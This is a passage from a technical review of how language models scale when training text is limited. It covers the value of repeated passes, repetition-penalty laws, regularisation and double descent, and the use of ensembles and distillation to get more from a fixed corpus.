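The limit follows from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which even an infinitely large model keeps the data term. In a compute-optimal run, the model term is β/α times the data term. To reach the same loss as the infinite model, such a run needs more text and more computation than a compute-optimal run on the fixed corpus, and its computation is larger by a factor of

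$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha\beta}}$$

The increase in computation is a factor of about 51 with the unrounded original constants and 56 with the corrected ones, whatever the size of the corpus. If computation grew fourfold each year, that increase would take about three years. Getting the same improvement from more text would take seven to nine times as much of it, or 2,100 to 2,600 trillion effective tokens if the corpus were 300 trillion. That is more than the top of the range for the indexed web, even after allowing for repetition.

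## What repeated passes over the same text are worth

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the old text again. The second pass is worth nearly as much as a pass over new text, but later passes are worth less, and too many make the model worse. The number of useful passes depends mainly on how much unique text there is per parameter.

### Four passes are nearly as good as new text

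Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of passes. They kept the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law but replaced the number of tokens processed with a smaller, effective number:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=U\left[1+\rho\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/\rho}\right)\right]$$

ρ was estimated at about 15. Under this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, within the range of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues assume for the world's stock of text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times the unique text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that made one pass over 178 billion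 tokens.

This formula allows extra passes to become worthless but never harmful. In some runs, however, such as those with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss. Muennighoff and colleagues left this effect out because they expected that suitable regularisation could prevent it.

### A penalty for too many passes

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every processed token in full but add a penalty for repetition:

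$$L=L_1(N,D)+P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\,\big(N/U^{\gamma}\big)^{\kappa}$$

Here L₁ is Hoffmann and colleagues' three-term law, with D = UR. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the combined formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters that made up to 16 passes over web text. The factors of the penalty are:

- **(R − 1)^δ**, the effect of the extra passes. The fitted δ is 1.68, so doubling the number of extra passes roughly triples the penalty.
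- **(N/U^γ)^κ**, the effect of the model's size relative to the unique text. With κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64, doubling the parameters multiplies the penalty by 2.5, and doubling the unique text divides it by 1.8.
- **P**, the overall scale, which depends on how the developer trains the model.

The table applies the fitted law to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. All values are in nats.

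| Passes | Data term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.005 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The loss is lowest at about eight passes. After that, the penalty grows faster than the data term shrinks.

This law explained 99% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula refitted to the same runs. It also works outside language. Godi, Kobylianskii and Gross (2026), in *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens*, fitted it to 48 runs of models that generate particle-collision events, where it explained 97% of the variation. Videau and colleagues' coupled law, with the same penalty added, explained 99.7%.

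The two approaches give opposite advice about how to use more computation on a fixed corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the number of parameters. Under the penalty law, once the compute budget is large enough, it is better to enlarge the model and make fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues compared the two approaches using 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The configuration chosen using the effective-data law, 950 million parameters and seven passes, gave a loss of 2.96 nats. The one chosen using the penalty law, 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, gave 2.88.

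They traced the disagreement to the constants for single-pass training, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and which fitted the new runs poorly. When the constants are refitted to the new runs, the effective-data law also recommends larger models and fewer passes. This partly supports Miñoza and colleagues, because a larger model can be a better use of computation than further passes when the amount of text is fixed.

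### The value and the cost of a repeated token

A model trained for R passes over U unique tokens can be compared with two other models of the same size. Comparing it with a model trained for one pass over the same U tokens shows how much the extra passes helped. Comparing it with a model trained for one pass over D = UR fresh tokens, which takes the same computation, shows how much worse the model is for lack of new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) makes both comparisons for the same models.

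To measure the gain, they find the amount of fresh text, U_eq, that would give the same loss in a single pass. The value of a repeated token is then

$$\eta=\frac{U_{\text{eq}}-U}{D-U}$$

η is 1 if repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they are worthless. In one run, a model with about 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and ended with the loss expected from 46.2 billion fresh ones. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, so η was 0.85. This figure is imprecise because more text hardly changes the loss at that point. An error of 0.002 bits per byte in the loss, about the difference between two runs of the same experiment, could put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

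The main experiment was a grid of 175 training runs on web text, using models with 23 to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 processed tokens per parameter, and up to 16 passes over the text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. With eight passes, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 of a fresh one at 300 tokens per parameter, but had zero or negative value at 5 tokens per parameter.

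The cost compared with fresh text, in bits per byte, closely followed

$$\Delta L=0.0203\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=\frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

where N counts all the parameters, including the embeddings. The variable z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. With about four bytes to a token, one bit per byte is roughly 2.8 nats per token.

For Muennighoff and colleagues' model with 8.7 billion parameters and four passes over 44 billion tokens,

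$$z=\frac{3\times8.7}{44}\approx0.59$$

The predicted increase in loss from repetition is 0.012 bits per byte, or about 0.03 nats per token. The measured increase was 0.5%, which is 0.010 to 0.015 nats per token if the loss was between two and three nats. The prediction is therefore two to three times too high, which is reasonably close for a model 24 times as large as any in the grid.

Chai and Xiong define the critical number of passes, R_c, as the number at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one. They found

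$$R_c\approx2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

with almost no further dependence on model size. This is four or five passes up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. It rises because adding text reduces the cost of repetition faster than it reduces the benefit of further data.

Since D = RU, we can solve for R_c in terms of the unique text U, which gives about 3.7(U/N)^0.32. A model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on the estimated 100 trillion unique tokens of usable web text, would reach this point after about eight passes. That model is nearly 30,000 times as large as the largest in the grid, so the eight passes only illustrate the formula.

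Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, or dropout, which switches off random neurons. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty coefficient P by about 70% in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, so a regularised model would probably tolerate more passes. Chai and Xiong also measured only the loss on fresh text, not performance on tasks. This is probably a smaller problem, because Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that models with the same loss did about equally well on benchmarks whether or not their training text had been repeated.

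### Larger models on the same text

Chai and Xiong also trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. The three smallest, with up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 passes. The table shows the other five models' losses in bits per byte.

| Parameters | Best number of passes | Lowest measured loss | Loss after 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | 1.015 | 1.019 |
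| 252 million | 7.9 | 0.999 | 1.028 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 0.993 | 1.087 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 0.979 | 1.260 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 0.964 | 1.550 |

Larger models reach a lower minimum loss than smaller ones and do so in fewer passes, but too many passes hurt them much more. The largest model reached its lowest loss after four passes, with only one unique token for every two parameters.

This result qualifies another of Chai and Xiong's conclusions, that a fixed corpus limits the useful size of a model as well as the useful number of passes. They calculated from the grid that the best run on a billion unique tokens has 297 million parameters and makes 5.6 passes, and that any further computation raises the loss. But the calculation covers only runs with at least five processed tokens per parameter. The model with 2 billion parameters had processed two tokens per parameter after its fourth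 pass, and it did better than every smaller model. Up to at least that size, enlarging the model still helped if the number of passes was chosen to suit it.

### Why earlier studies seemed to conflict

Xue and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models suffer more from repetition, while others found that model size hardly matters. According to Chai and Xiong, the answer depends on what researchers hold fixed as they enlarge the model. They tested three designs:

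| Held fixed | Effect of a larger model on z | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens, U | z grows in proportion to N | Best number of passes falls from 15 to 4 between 127 million and 2 billion parameters |
| Unique tokens per parameter, U/N | z falls slightly | Best number of passes stays near 4 between 23 million and 1.2 billion parameters |
| Processed tokens per parameter, D/N | z falls slightly | Cost of repetition falls by a third between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters |

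When the amount of text grows with the size of the model, z falls slightly because embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model. In the last design, half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw eight times.

Xue and colleagues fixed U, so z rose with model size. Muennighoff and colleagues' result for four passes corresponds to a z of only about 0.6. The worst damage came from repeating a small part of the corpus many times. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) found that repeating even a small fraction of the data can severely degrade a model if the fraction recurs at the wrong frequency. Muennighoff and colleagues cite one such case, in which 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, making z very large for that subset.

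With γ = 0.64, Lovelace and colleagues' law implies that doubling both the model and the unique text raises the penalty by 40%, whereas z would stay the same. Under strong weight decay, their γ was 1.04, which agrees much better with z.

Researchers also disagree about whether more text per parameter makes repetition more or less useful. Qin and colleagues kept the effective-data formula but let its ceiling depend on model size and the amount of text. In their fit, repeated tokens are worth less when there are more unique tokens per parameter. They recommend four passes only for models with about 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models or larger corpora.

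Chai and Xiong found the opposite with a more direct method. They read the value of a repeated token from measured single-pass runs, while Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted law. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in such a law becomes a large error in the inferred amount of data. When Chai and Xiong tried the same inference on their own runs, the trend disappeared. In 21 of the 80 cases they could check, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text, which an effective-data formula can't describe. Part of the disagreement may still be real, because Qin and colleagues adjusted the weight decay for their models and Chai and Xiong used none.

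### Order, source and near-duplicates

Two runs with the same model size, unique text and number of passes can still end with different losses, mainly because of the order of the text. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary passes through the whole corpus with a schedule that repeated each section several times in a row before moving on. Repeating sections in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while shuffling the sections within each pass changed it by less than 0.01.

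The consecutive schedule also nearly closed the gap between the model's loss on text it had seen and its loss on fresh text. In a model with 511 million parameters, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte even as the loss on fresh text rose. Repetition can therefore do harm even when the gap is small.

Code tolerates less repetition than prose. After a 59-million-parameter model made 16 passes over text from GitHub, its loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, whereas the loss of a model trained on books did not rise. Across seven sources, loss rose more when individual tokens were more predictable.

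Splitting the text into different tokens on each pass helped only with many passes. It lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 passes but raised it by 0.010 at four.

Repeating only part of a corpus follows a different pattern from repeating all of it. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept the computation spent on repeated text constant and varied the number of repeats. The damage was greatest when a medium-sized subset recurred a moderate number of times, probably because a large subset repeated a few times still teaches the model something new, while a tiny one takes little capacity to memorise. Chai and Xiong tested up to 32 repeats of a subset, and every mixture with repeated text did worse than fresh text. Filling a third of the training run with a small subset seen four times was slightly worse than filling half of it with a larger subset seen twice,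 although the number of distinct tokens was the same.

Developers usually remove exact copies from a corpus, but two documents can carry the same information in different words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that documents with the same meaning push a model's parameters in increasingly similar directions as the model becomes more capable, while smaller models respond more to shared wording. Documents with nearly the same meaning also become much more common as a corpus grows to hundreds of billions of tokens. When training runs drew from a limited pool of documents, performance fell only a little for small models but much more for larger ones.

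The effective size of U may therefore shrink as models improve. The estimate of 100 trillion unique tokens on the web counts a news story and its rewrites separately, but a large model may learn little more from all of them than from several passes over the original.

### What further passes cannot do

Further passes can reduce optimisation error, but they add no independent samples. Regression theory shows how far they can lower the loss.

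Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, study linear regression with k features and n independent samples. Stochastic gradient descent makes R passes with the best constant learning rate, and the loss is half the squared error. If R is much smaller than ln n, the result is almost as good as a single pass over Rn fresh samples. If R is much larger, the excess loss settles at

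$$\frac{\sigma^2k}{2n}$$

where σ² is the noise variance. This is the large-sample estimation error of exact least squares, and R does not appear in it. The optimisation error has become negligible, and only new samples would help.

Repetition can increase the effective sample size by a factor proportional to ln n before the error reaches this floor. If all features have the same variance, the factor is (ln n)/4, or about 3.5 for a million samples and 5.2 for a billion. The logarithm comes from the constant learning rate. With a suitably decaying rate, a single pass already gets within a constant factor of the floor, so repetition helps less.

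Yan and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter language model on 0.2 to 2 billion unique tokens. With a billion unique tokens, repeated text remained at least three-quarters as good as fresh text for about five passes, and the number of passes rose slowly as the corpus grew. Since the model size was fixed, a larger corpus meant more text per parameter, so this result supports Chai and Xiong over Qin and colleagues.

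Another of Yan and colleagues' models has no noise, but each data point shows only one feature, and some features are rare. Further passes remove the error on every feature that occurs in the dataset but can't reduce the error on features that never occur, just as rereading a corpus cannot teach a model a fact that isn't in it.

Noise explains why the loss can eventually rise. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, extend the earlier regression theory, in which training learns the directions with the most variance first. Let the variance of the i-th direction be i⁻ᵃ, and let that direction account for i⁻ᵇ of the outcome's variance, with a greater than b and b greater than 1. After R passes over n samples, a very large model has learned about (Rn)^(1/a) directions. Up to constants and logarithms, its excess loss is

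$$(Rn)^{-(b-1)/a}+\frac{(Rn)^{1/a}}{n}$$

The first term comes from directions the model has not yet learned, and further passes reduce it as fresh samples would. The second comes from noise in the directions it has learned. Its denominator is n rather than Rn because the noise is the same on every pass, so it does not average out. The table uses a million samples, a = 2 and b = 1.5, with all constants set to 1.

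| Passes | Unlearned directions | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.037 |

The best stopping point is about 40 passes. The model has not yet fully fitted its sample by then, so the optimisation error in the four-part split of the loss is negative. Repetition helps less if a equals b, as in the simplest version of the earlier theory, because a single pass then already achieves the best rate.

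A small model behaves differently because it cannot learn more directions than it has parameters. With 1,000 parameters, the noise term in this example never exceeds 0.001, however many passes the model makes, but an approximation error of about 0.032 remains. Similarly, the loss of Chai and Xiong's smallest models did not clearly rise in 64 passes. A larger model can learn more from the same samples but can also fit more of their noise, so it benefits from its size only if training stops early enough or regularisation limits what it fits.

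## What larger models, regularisation and ensembles gain from a fixed corpus

A developer with a fixed corpus can keep enlarging a model without making it worse, provided that the regularisation suits each size. In experiments on a few hundred million tokens, though, enlarging the model soon stops helping. Averaging several models, and changing how each one learns from the text, lowers the loss further.

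### Why a larger model need not do worse

Miñoza and colleagues' formula for the best width assumes that estimation error grows with the number of neurons, as it does in classical theory. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) added a second fall in error, called double descent, to the textbook U-shaped curve. Double descent shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to estimation error.

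Linear regression is the simplest example of the second descent. Suppose there are 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs, and the outcome is a weighted sum of them with a variance of 1, plus noise with a variance of 0.04. The model has 500 training samples and uses only k random combinations of the inputs, called features. If k is above 500, many sets of coefficients fit the samples exactly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The last two columns of the table are for ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to this sum to the training loss. Weight decay has much the same effect in a neural network.

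| Features, k | Approximation error | Excess loss, no penalty | Excess loss, best penalty | Estimation error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 3.19 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 490 | 0.51 | 30.5 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 600 | 0.40 | 2.72 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With about 500 features, the model can only just fit every sample, and it needs very large coefficients to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 features, it can fit the same samples with small coefficients. The penalty removes the peak by preventing large coefficients, whatever the number of features.

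Estimation error still rises with model size in the last column, but approximation error falls faster, so total error falls. At 1,000 features, only estimation error is left, and the model is short of data.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that, in this setting, adding features never raises the expected loss if the best penalty is used for each number of features. They proved the same for adding samples in a related setting. Without a penalty, more data can raise the loss. With 600 features, for example, going from 500 to 590 samples would raise the excess loss from 2.7 to about 29. Their proofs require inputs that vary equally in all directions. They also constructed a case where the noise differs from input to input and extra samples raise the loss even with the best penalty.

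Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, extended the result to inputs with any pattern of variation. They study networks in which training adjusts only the last layer, so the other neurons act as k random features. Their analysis assigns each independent pattern in the data a learnability, ℓ, between 0 (not learned) and 1 (fully learned), and finds that

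$$\sum_i \ell_i\le\min(n,k)$$

A network with a trillion features and a million samples can therefore learn at most the equivalent of a million patterns. The extra features instead bring the network closer to an infinitely wide one, which is the best network of this kind if the penalty is well chosen. The derivation of the loss formula is not rigorous, but the formula closely predicted the results of experiments on small photographs.

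But the gain from extra features can become negligible. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), the error of such models falls until there are about as many features as samples, then stays roughly level. Language models also learn their features, which this theory does not cover. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says there is still no complete theory of double descent, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that double descent does not mean larger models always do better.

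### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited computation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how much a language model gains from being larger when text is scarce but computation is not. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, and with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss at any size was about 3.75 nats.

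They then tuned weight decay as well, changing one setting at a time until no single change improved the model. The best weight decay was up to about 30 times the usual value, and the loss now fell steadily with size:

$$L=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

where N is in billions of parameters. The last column of the table shows how far each size is from the limit of 3.43 nats under this formula.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes | Distance from the limit |
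|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.35 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.17 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.035 |

Even an infinitely large model would therefore improve on the 1.4-billion-parameter model by only about 0.035 nats. This estimate is imprecise, because the formula has three constants fitted to four points, and repeating the runs with other random seeds moved the limit by up to 0.02 nats.

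Making the model larger would leave most of the excess loss in place. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from runs on up to 1.6 billion tokens that the loss would approach 1.89 to 1.96 nats with unlimited text. If that is the irreducible loss, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is about 1.5 nats above it, and unlimited size would remove about 2% of that gap. The model has seven parameters for every unique token, and estimation error clearly limits it. The claim that width becomes the limit once data are fixed is therefore wrong for this model, though it could still hold for one that is small relative to its corpus.

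Kim and colleagues suggest that their exponent of 1.02, three times the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, arises because better use of the data makes loss fall faster as models grow. It also matches the exponent that Atanasov and colleagues expect for enlarging a resource that is not the bottleneck. The match is only suggestive, because their theory measures model size in features, not parameters. If a transformer's loss fell as 1/width, its exponent in the parameter count N would be only about a third.

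### Ensembles lower the limit

The loss asymptote of 3.43 nats depends on the training recipe as well as the corpus. Kim and colleagues lowered it without adding text. They trained K models of the same size, each with its own random starting weights and data order, and averaged their logits (the scores from which a model computes its probabilities). With 300 million parameters per model, the loss approached 3.34 nats as K grew, at a rate close to 1/K. Three models together already achieved a lower loss than the limit for a single model of any size.

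Averaging away independent random variation should give a rate of 1/K. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) traces the peak of double descent in random-feature regression to an interaction between two sources of randomness, the sample and the starting weights. An ensemble averages over the starting weights, but its members share the same sample.

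Averaging removes some of the overfitting, so each member can fit its data more closely. Kim and colleagues found that training members for about twice as many passes with half the weight decay lowered the limit to 3.27, even though each member would do worse alone. Larger members helped too, and the extrapolated limit for infinitely many, infinitely large members is 3.17.

In some theoretical models, one large network is at least as good as an ensemble with the same total number of parameters. Kim and colleagues point to a theory in which the ensemble can be better because the data contain several clues to the same answer. Each network tends to learn one of these clues, and separately trained networks learn different ones.

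Distillation, training one model to imitate another, gives the clearest evidence about which error the ensemble removed. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, which had a loss of 3.32, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the corpus alone, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

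The two single models have the same architecture and size, so they belong to the same model class, which contains a function with a loss of 3.36. At least 0.21 nats of the ordinary model's loss therefore came from estimation and optimisation error rather than approximation error. The student's loss was also below the 3.43 limit for a single model of unlimited size trained without distillation.

Kim and colleagues express these gains as the amount of text the standard recipe would need to do equally well. The first two rows of the table are based on measured losses, and the last two are based on extrapolated limits.

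| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|
| One regularised model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times |
| One regularised model of unlimited size | 2.29 times |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 5.17 times |

They also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the run on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings, while a smaller batch size alone had raised the score on the 4 billion tokens by 3.9 points. Ensembling added 4.8 points, and weight decay did not help.

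### Masked text and diffusion models

Stronger regularisation also explains much of a reported advantage of diffusion language models. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion model learns to fill in randomly masked tokens anywhere in a passage. Earlier studies found that diffusion models do better when text is scarce, but those studies trained both kinds of model with a weight decay of 0.1.

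Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Tuned for the autoregressive model | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The autoregressive and diffusion models also had similar losses at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The figures for diffusion models are upper bounds on the loss, so the slightly higher value in the second row does not prove that the diffusion model is worse. Even with weak weight decay, diffusion models avoided the sharp rise in loss that repeated passes cause in autoregressive models. Masking itself therefore seems to act as a regulariser.

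Xu and colleagues tried adding random masking to ordinary training. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the original text and once from a copy with random tokens masked, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. A model can often memorise a passage by using an unusual detail in it as a cue. Masking sometimes hides that detail, so the model has to rely on patterns that recur elsewhere.

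On 100 million tokens, adding masking to strong weight decay lowered the loss by about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that, at 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helped as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text. It also helped on code, even though the settings were tuned only for prose. The most striking benchmark gain, from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, means little because random guessing would score 50%.

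### Scarce text costs large models more

Xu and colleagues also trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, tuning the settings for all 20 combinations. The loss from having only 100 million tokens instead of 400 million grew with model size. Small models couldn't make full use of even the smaller corpus, so they were closer to saturation, while the large ones were short of data. An additive law such as Hoffmann and colleagues' cannot represent this pattern, so Xu and colleagues propose a law that they call SoftQ:

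$$L-E=\left(A\,N^{-\rho}+B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

The loss above E falls as N to the power −α when text is unlimited, and as U to the power −α/(1+α) when model size is unlimited. Both exponents come from the theory in which a network learns discrete skills in order of usefulness. The constant ρ controls how sharply the law switches from one limit to the other. SoftQ is a special case of Videau and colleagues' coupled law, with one fewer constant because theory ties the exponents together. SoftQ does not include the number of passes because it describes the best loss that tuning can reach.

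The table gives the typical prediction error in nats. For the middle column, Xu and colleagues fitted each law to the smaller corpora and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens.

| Law | All 20 combinations | Predicted losses at 400 million tokens | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
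| SoftQ with ρ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

SoftQ's success on a second laboratory's runs is good evidence for the interaction. It is much weaker evidence about the irreducible loss. For a model of unlimited size, the fitted curve is

$$L=0.306+2.249\,U^{-0.125}$$

with U in billions of tokens. An irreducible loss of 0.306 nats is far below Kim and colleagues' 1.89 to 1.96, although both groups trained on text from the same collection. As with Videau and colleagues' fits, the range of the data is too narrow to settle the floor.

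### Tuning and ensembling on a budget

Developers have limited computation and must divide it among larger models, more passes and more ensemble members. Baron and colleagues worked out how to do this for 100 million tokens. They added an ensemble term to Lovelace and colleagues' penalty law and searched for the best learning rate and weight decay for 110 combinations of model size, corpus size and number of passes. By their fit, the best weight decay rises by about 32% when model size doubles and by 58% when the number of passes doubles, but falls by 45% when the amount of unique text doubles.

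The older recipe, with fixed settings and no ensemble, reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10¹⁹ operations and got worse with more computation. Baron and colleagues' recipe reached 3.27 with the same computation and went below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations. Under their law, once the computation budget is large, the optimal model size and number of passes stay nearly constant, and most additional computation goes to more ensemble members.

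Tuning without ensembling was less reliable. At the largest budgets, the loss of single models was higher than predicted and began to rise, perhaps because their settings were extrapolated to much larger models or many more passes. Kim and colleagues found steady improvement when they searched for the best settings at each size. The theorems also guarantee improvement only with the best penalty. A developer who can afford only one large run has to predict the best settings from smaller runs, and errors in those settings can cancel the benefit of a larger model.

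### The Slowrun competition

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public competition to reach the lowest loss on fresh text after training on a fixed set of 100 million tokens. Its least restricted track allows up to a week on 64 processors. The table shows some of the steps that lowered the record. The last row uses the same training text and a similar model but is not from the official record table.

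| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Eight such models, averaged | 3.264 |
| 5 March | Better architecture and longer training | 3.166 |
| 7 March | Each model also imitates the previous one | 3.126 |
| 31 March | Twenty models, averaging probabilities | 3.024 |
| 23 April | More models and further changes to training | 3.001 |
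| June | Many snapshots from a few training runs | 2.987 |

Model size contributed little to this progress. In the track limited to one hour on eight processors, the record fell from 3.402 to 3.195 by 26 April, although by early April a model with 1.4 billion parameters had replaced the original, which had 2.7 billion. Entrants got more from the same text in the same time by shuffling it on every pass, changing the architecture, averaging the weights from different points in training and having models predict several tokens ahead.

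Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) produced the June result in *q0*. Training several models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate within a run and saved a snapshot each time the rate reached its lowest point. They also trained each new snapshot to imitate the one before it. They chose how much weight to give each snapshot by testing combinations on a small set of held-out text. After about 56 passes, this method matched an ensemble trained for 256 passes in total, and it kept improving up to 960. That many passes would ruin a single ordinary model, but here they produced many different models.

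They calculate that the method is worth 12.9 times as much text. This figure isn't comparable to Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because the baseline here is a much weaker model, with a loss of 4.73 on the same 100 million tokens. By the same measure, an ordinary ensemble was worth about ten times as much text, so the new method improved on that by a factor of about 1.3.

### Whether the gains would survive at trillions of tokens

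Kim and colleagues expect their recipes to reduce the data needed by a similar factor on larger corpora. In their experiments, the reduction stayed above fivefold from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. They also fitted a curve to each recipe's best loss as the corpus grew, and the curves had similar exponents, between 0.23 and 0.24, and similar limits. If the true exponents and limits are the same for all recipes, the reduction is the same factor at any scale. A fivefold reduction would postpone a shortage of text by about two years if datasets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

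Even then, the improvement in loss would shrink as the corpus grew, because extra text is worth less when there is already a lot of it. The gap between the standard recipe and the limit for ensembles is 0.58 nats at 200 million tokens. If the gap shrinks as a power law with an exponent of 0.235, it would be about 0.03 nats at 100 trillion tokens, the estimated amount of unique usable text on the web.

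That extrapolation extends to a corpus more than 60,000 times the size of the largest one tested. Each curve rests on four points, most of which are extrapolated limits, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the fits are noisy. Such calculations can go badly wrong. SoftQ's curve for unlimited size predicts a loss of 0.84 nats at 100 trillion tokens, less than half of the roughly 1.8 nats that the corrected Hoffmann fit gives for the irreducible loss. Different tokenisers make losses hard to compare exactly, but are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Xu and colleagues list the small scale of their experiments as a limitation, and Q Labs describes scaling beyond 100 million tokens as "an open empirical question".

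The experiments also use far more computation per token than would be feasible on a web-sized corpus. Kim and colleagues' largest model has seven parameters per unique token and trains for eight passes over the data. To match that with 100 trillion tokens, a developer would need 700 trillion parameters and about 3.4 × 10³⁰ operations. That is nearly 70 times the computation of the training run at which Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to have used all public text. Models at that point would probably have far fewer parameters per token than Kim and colleagues' model, so they would overfit less and gain less from strong regularisation.

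Baron and colleagues expect comparable gains on larger corpora at similar ratios of computation to text, but their own rule for ensembles is stricter. Training two models instead of one becomes worthwhile at about

$$C\approx1.4\times10^4\,U^{1.9}$$

operations, where U is in tokens. Ten times as much text therefore requires about 80 times as much computation. For 100 trillion tokens the threshold is 5.6 × 10³⁰ operations, which suggests that ensembles would not be the best use of computation when general text first runs short.

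Ensembles could become worthwhile much sooner in a language or subject with little text. With 10²⁶ operations, the rule favours an ensemble for any corpus below about 320 billion tokens. For 0.7 trillion tokens, the low estimate of usable Chinese text on the indexed web, the rule favours an ensemble above about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is less than a third of Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model.

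## Whether data generated by models count as new data

A developer who runs out of human text can also generate more text with models. Text generated only from a model adds no information about the source of the human text, but it can still lower the loss because ordinary training leaves some of a corpus's information unused. Tasks whose answers a program can check are a different kind of data, and their supply does not depend on how much people write.

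### What the data-processing inequality rules out

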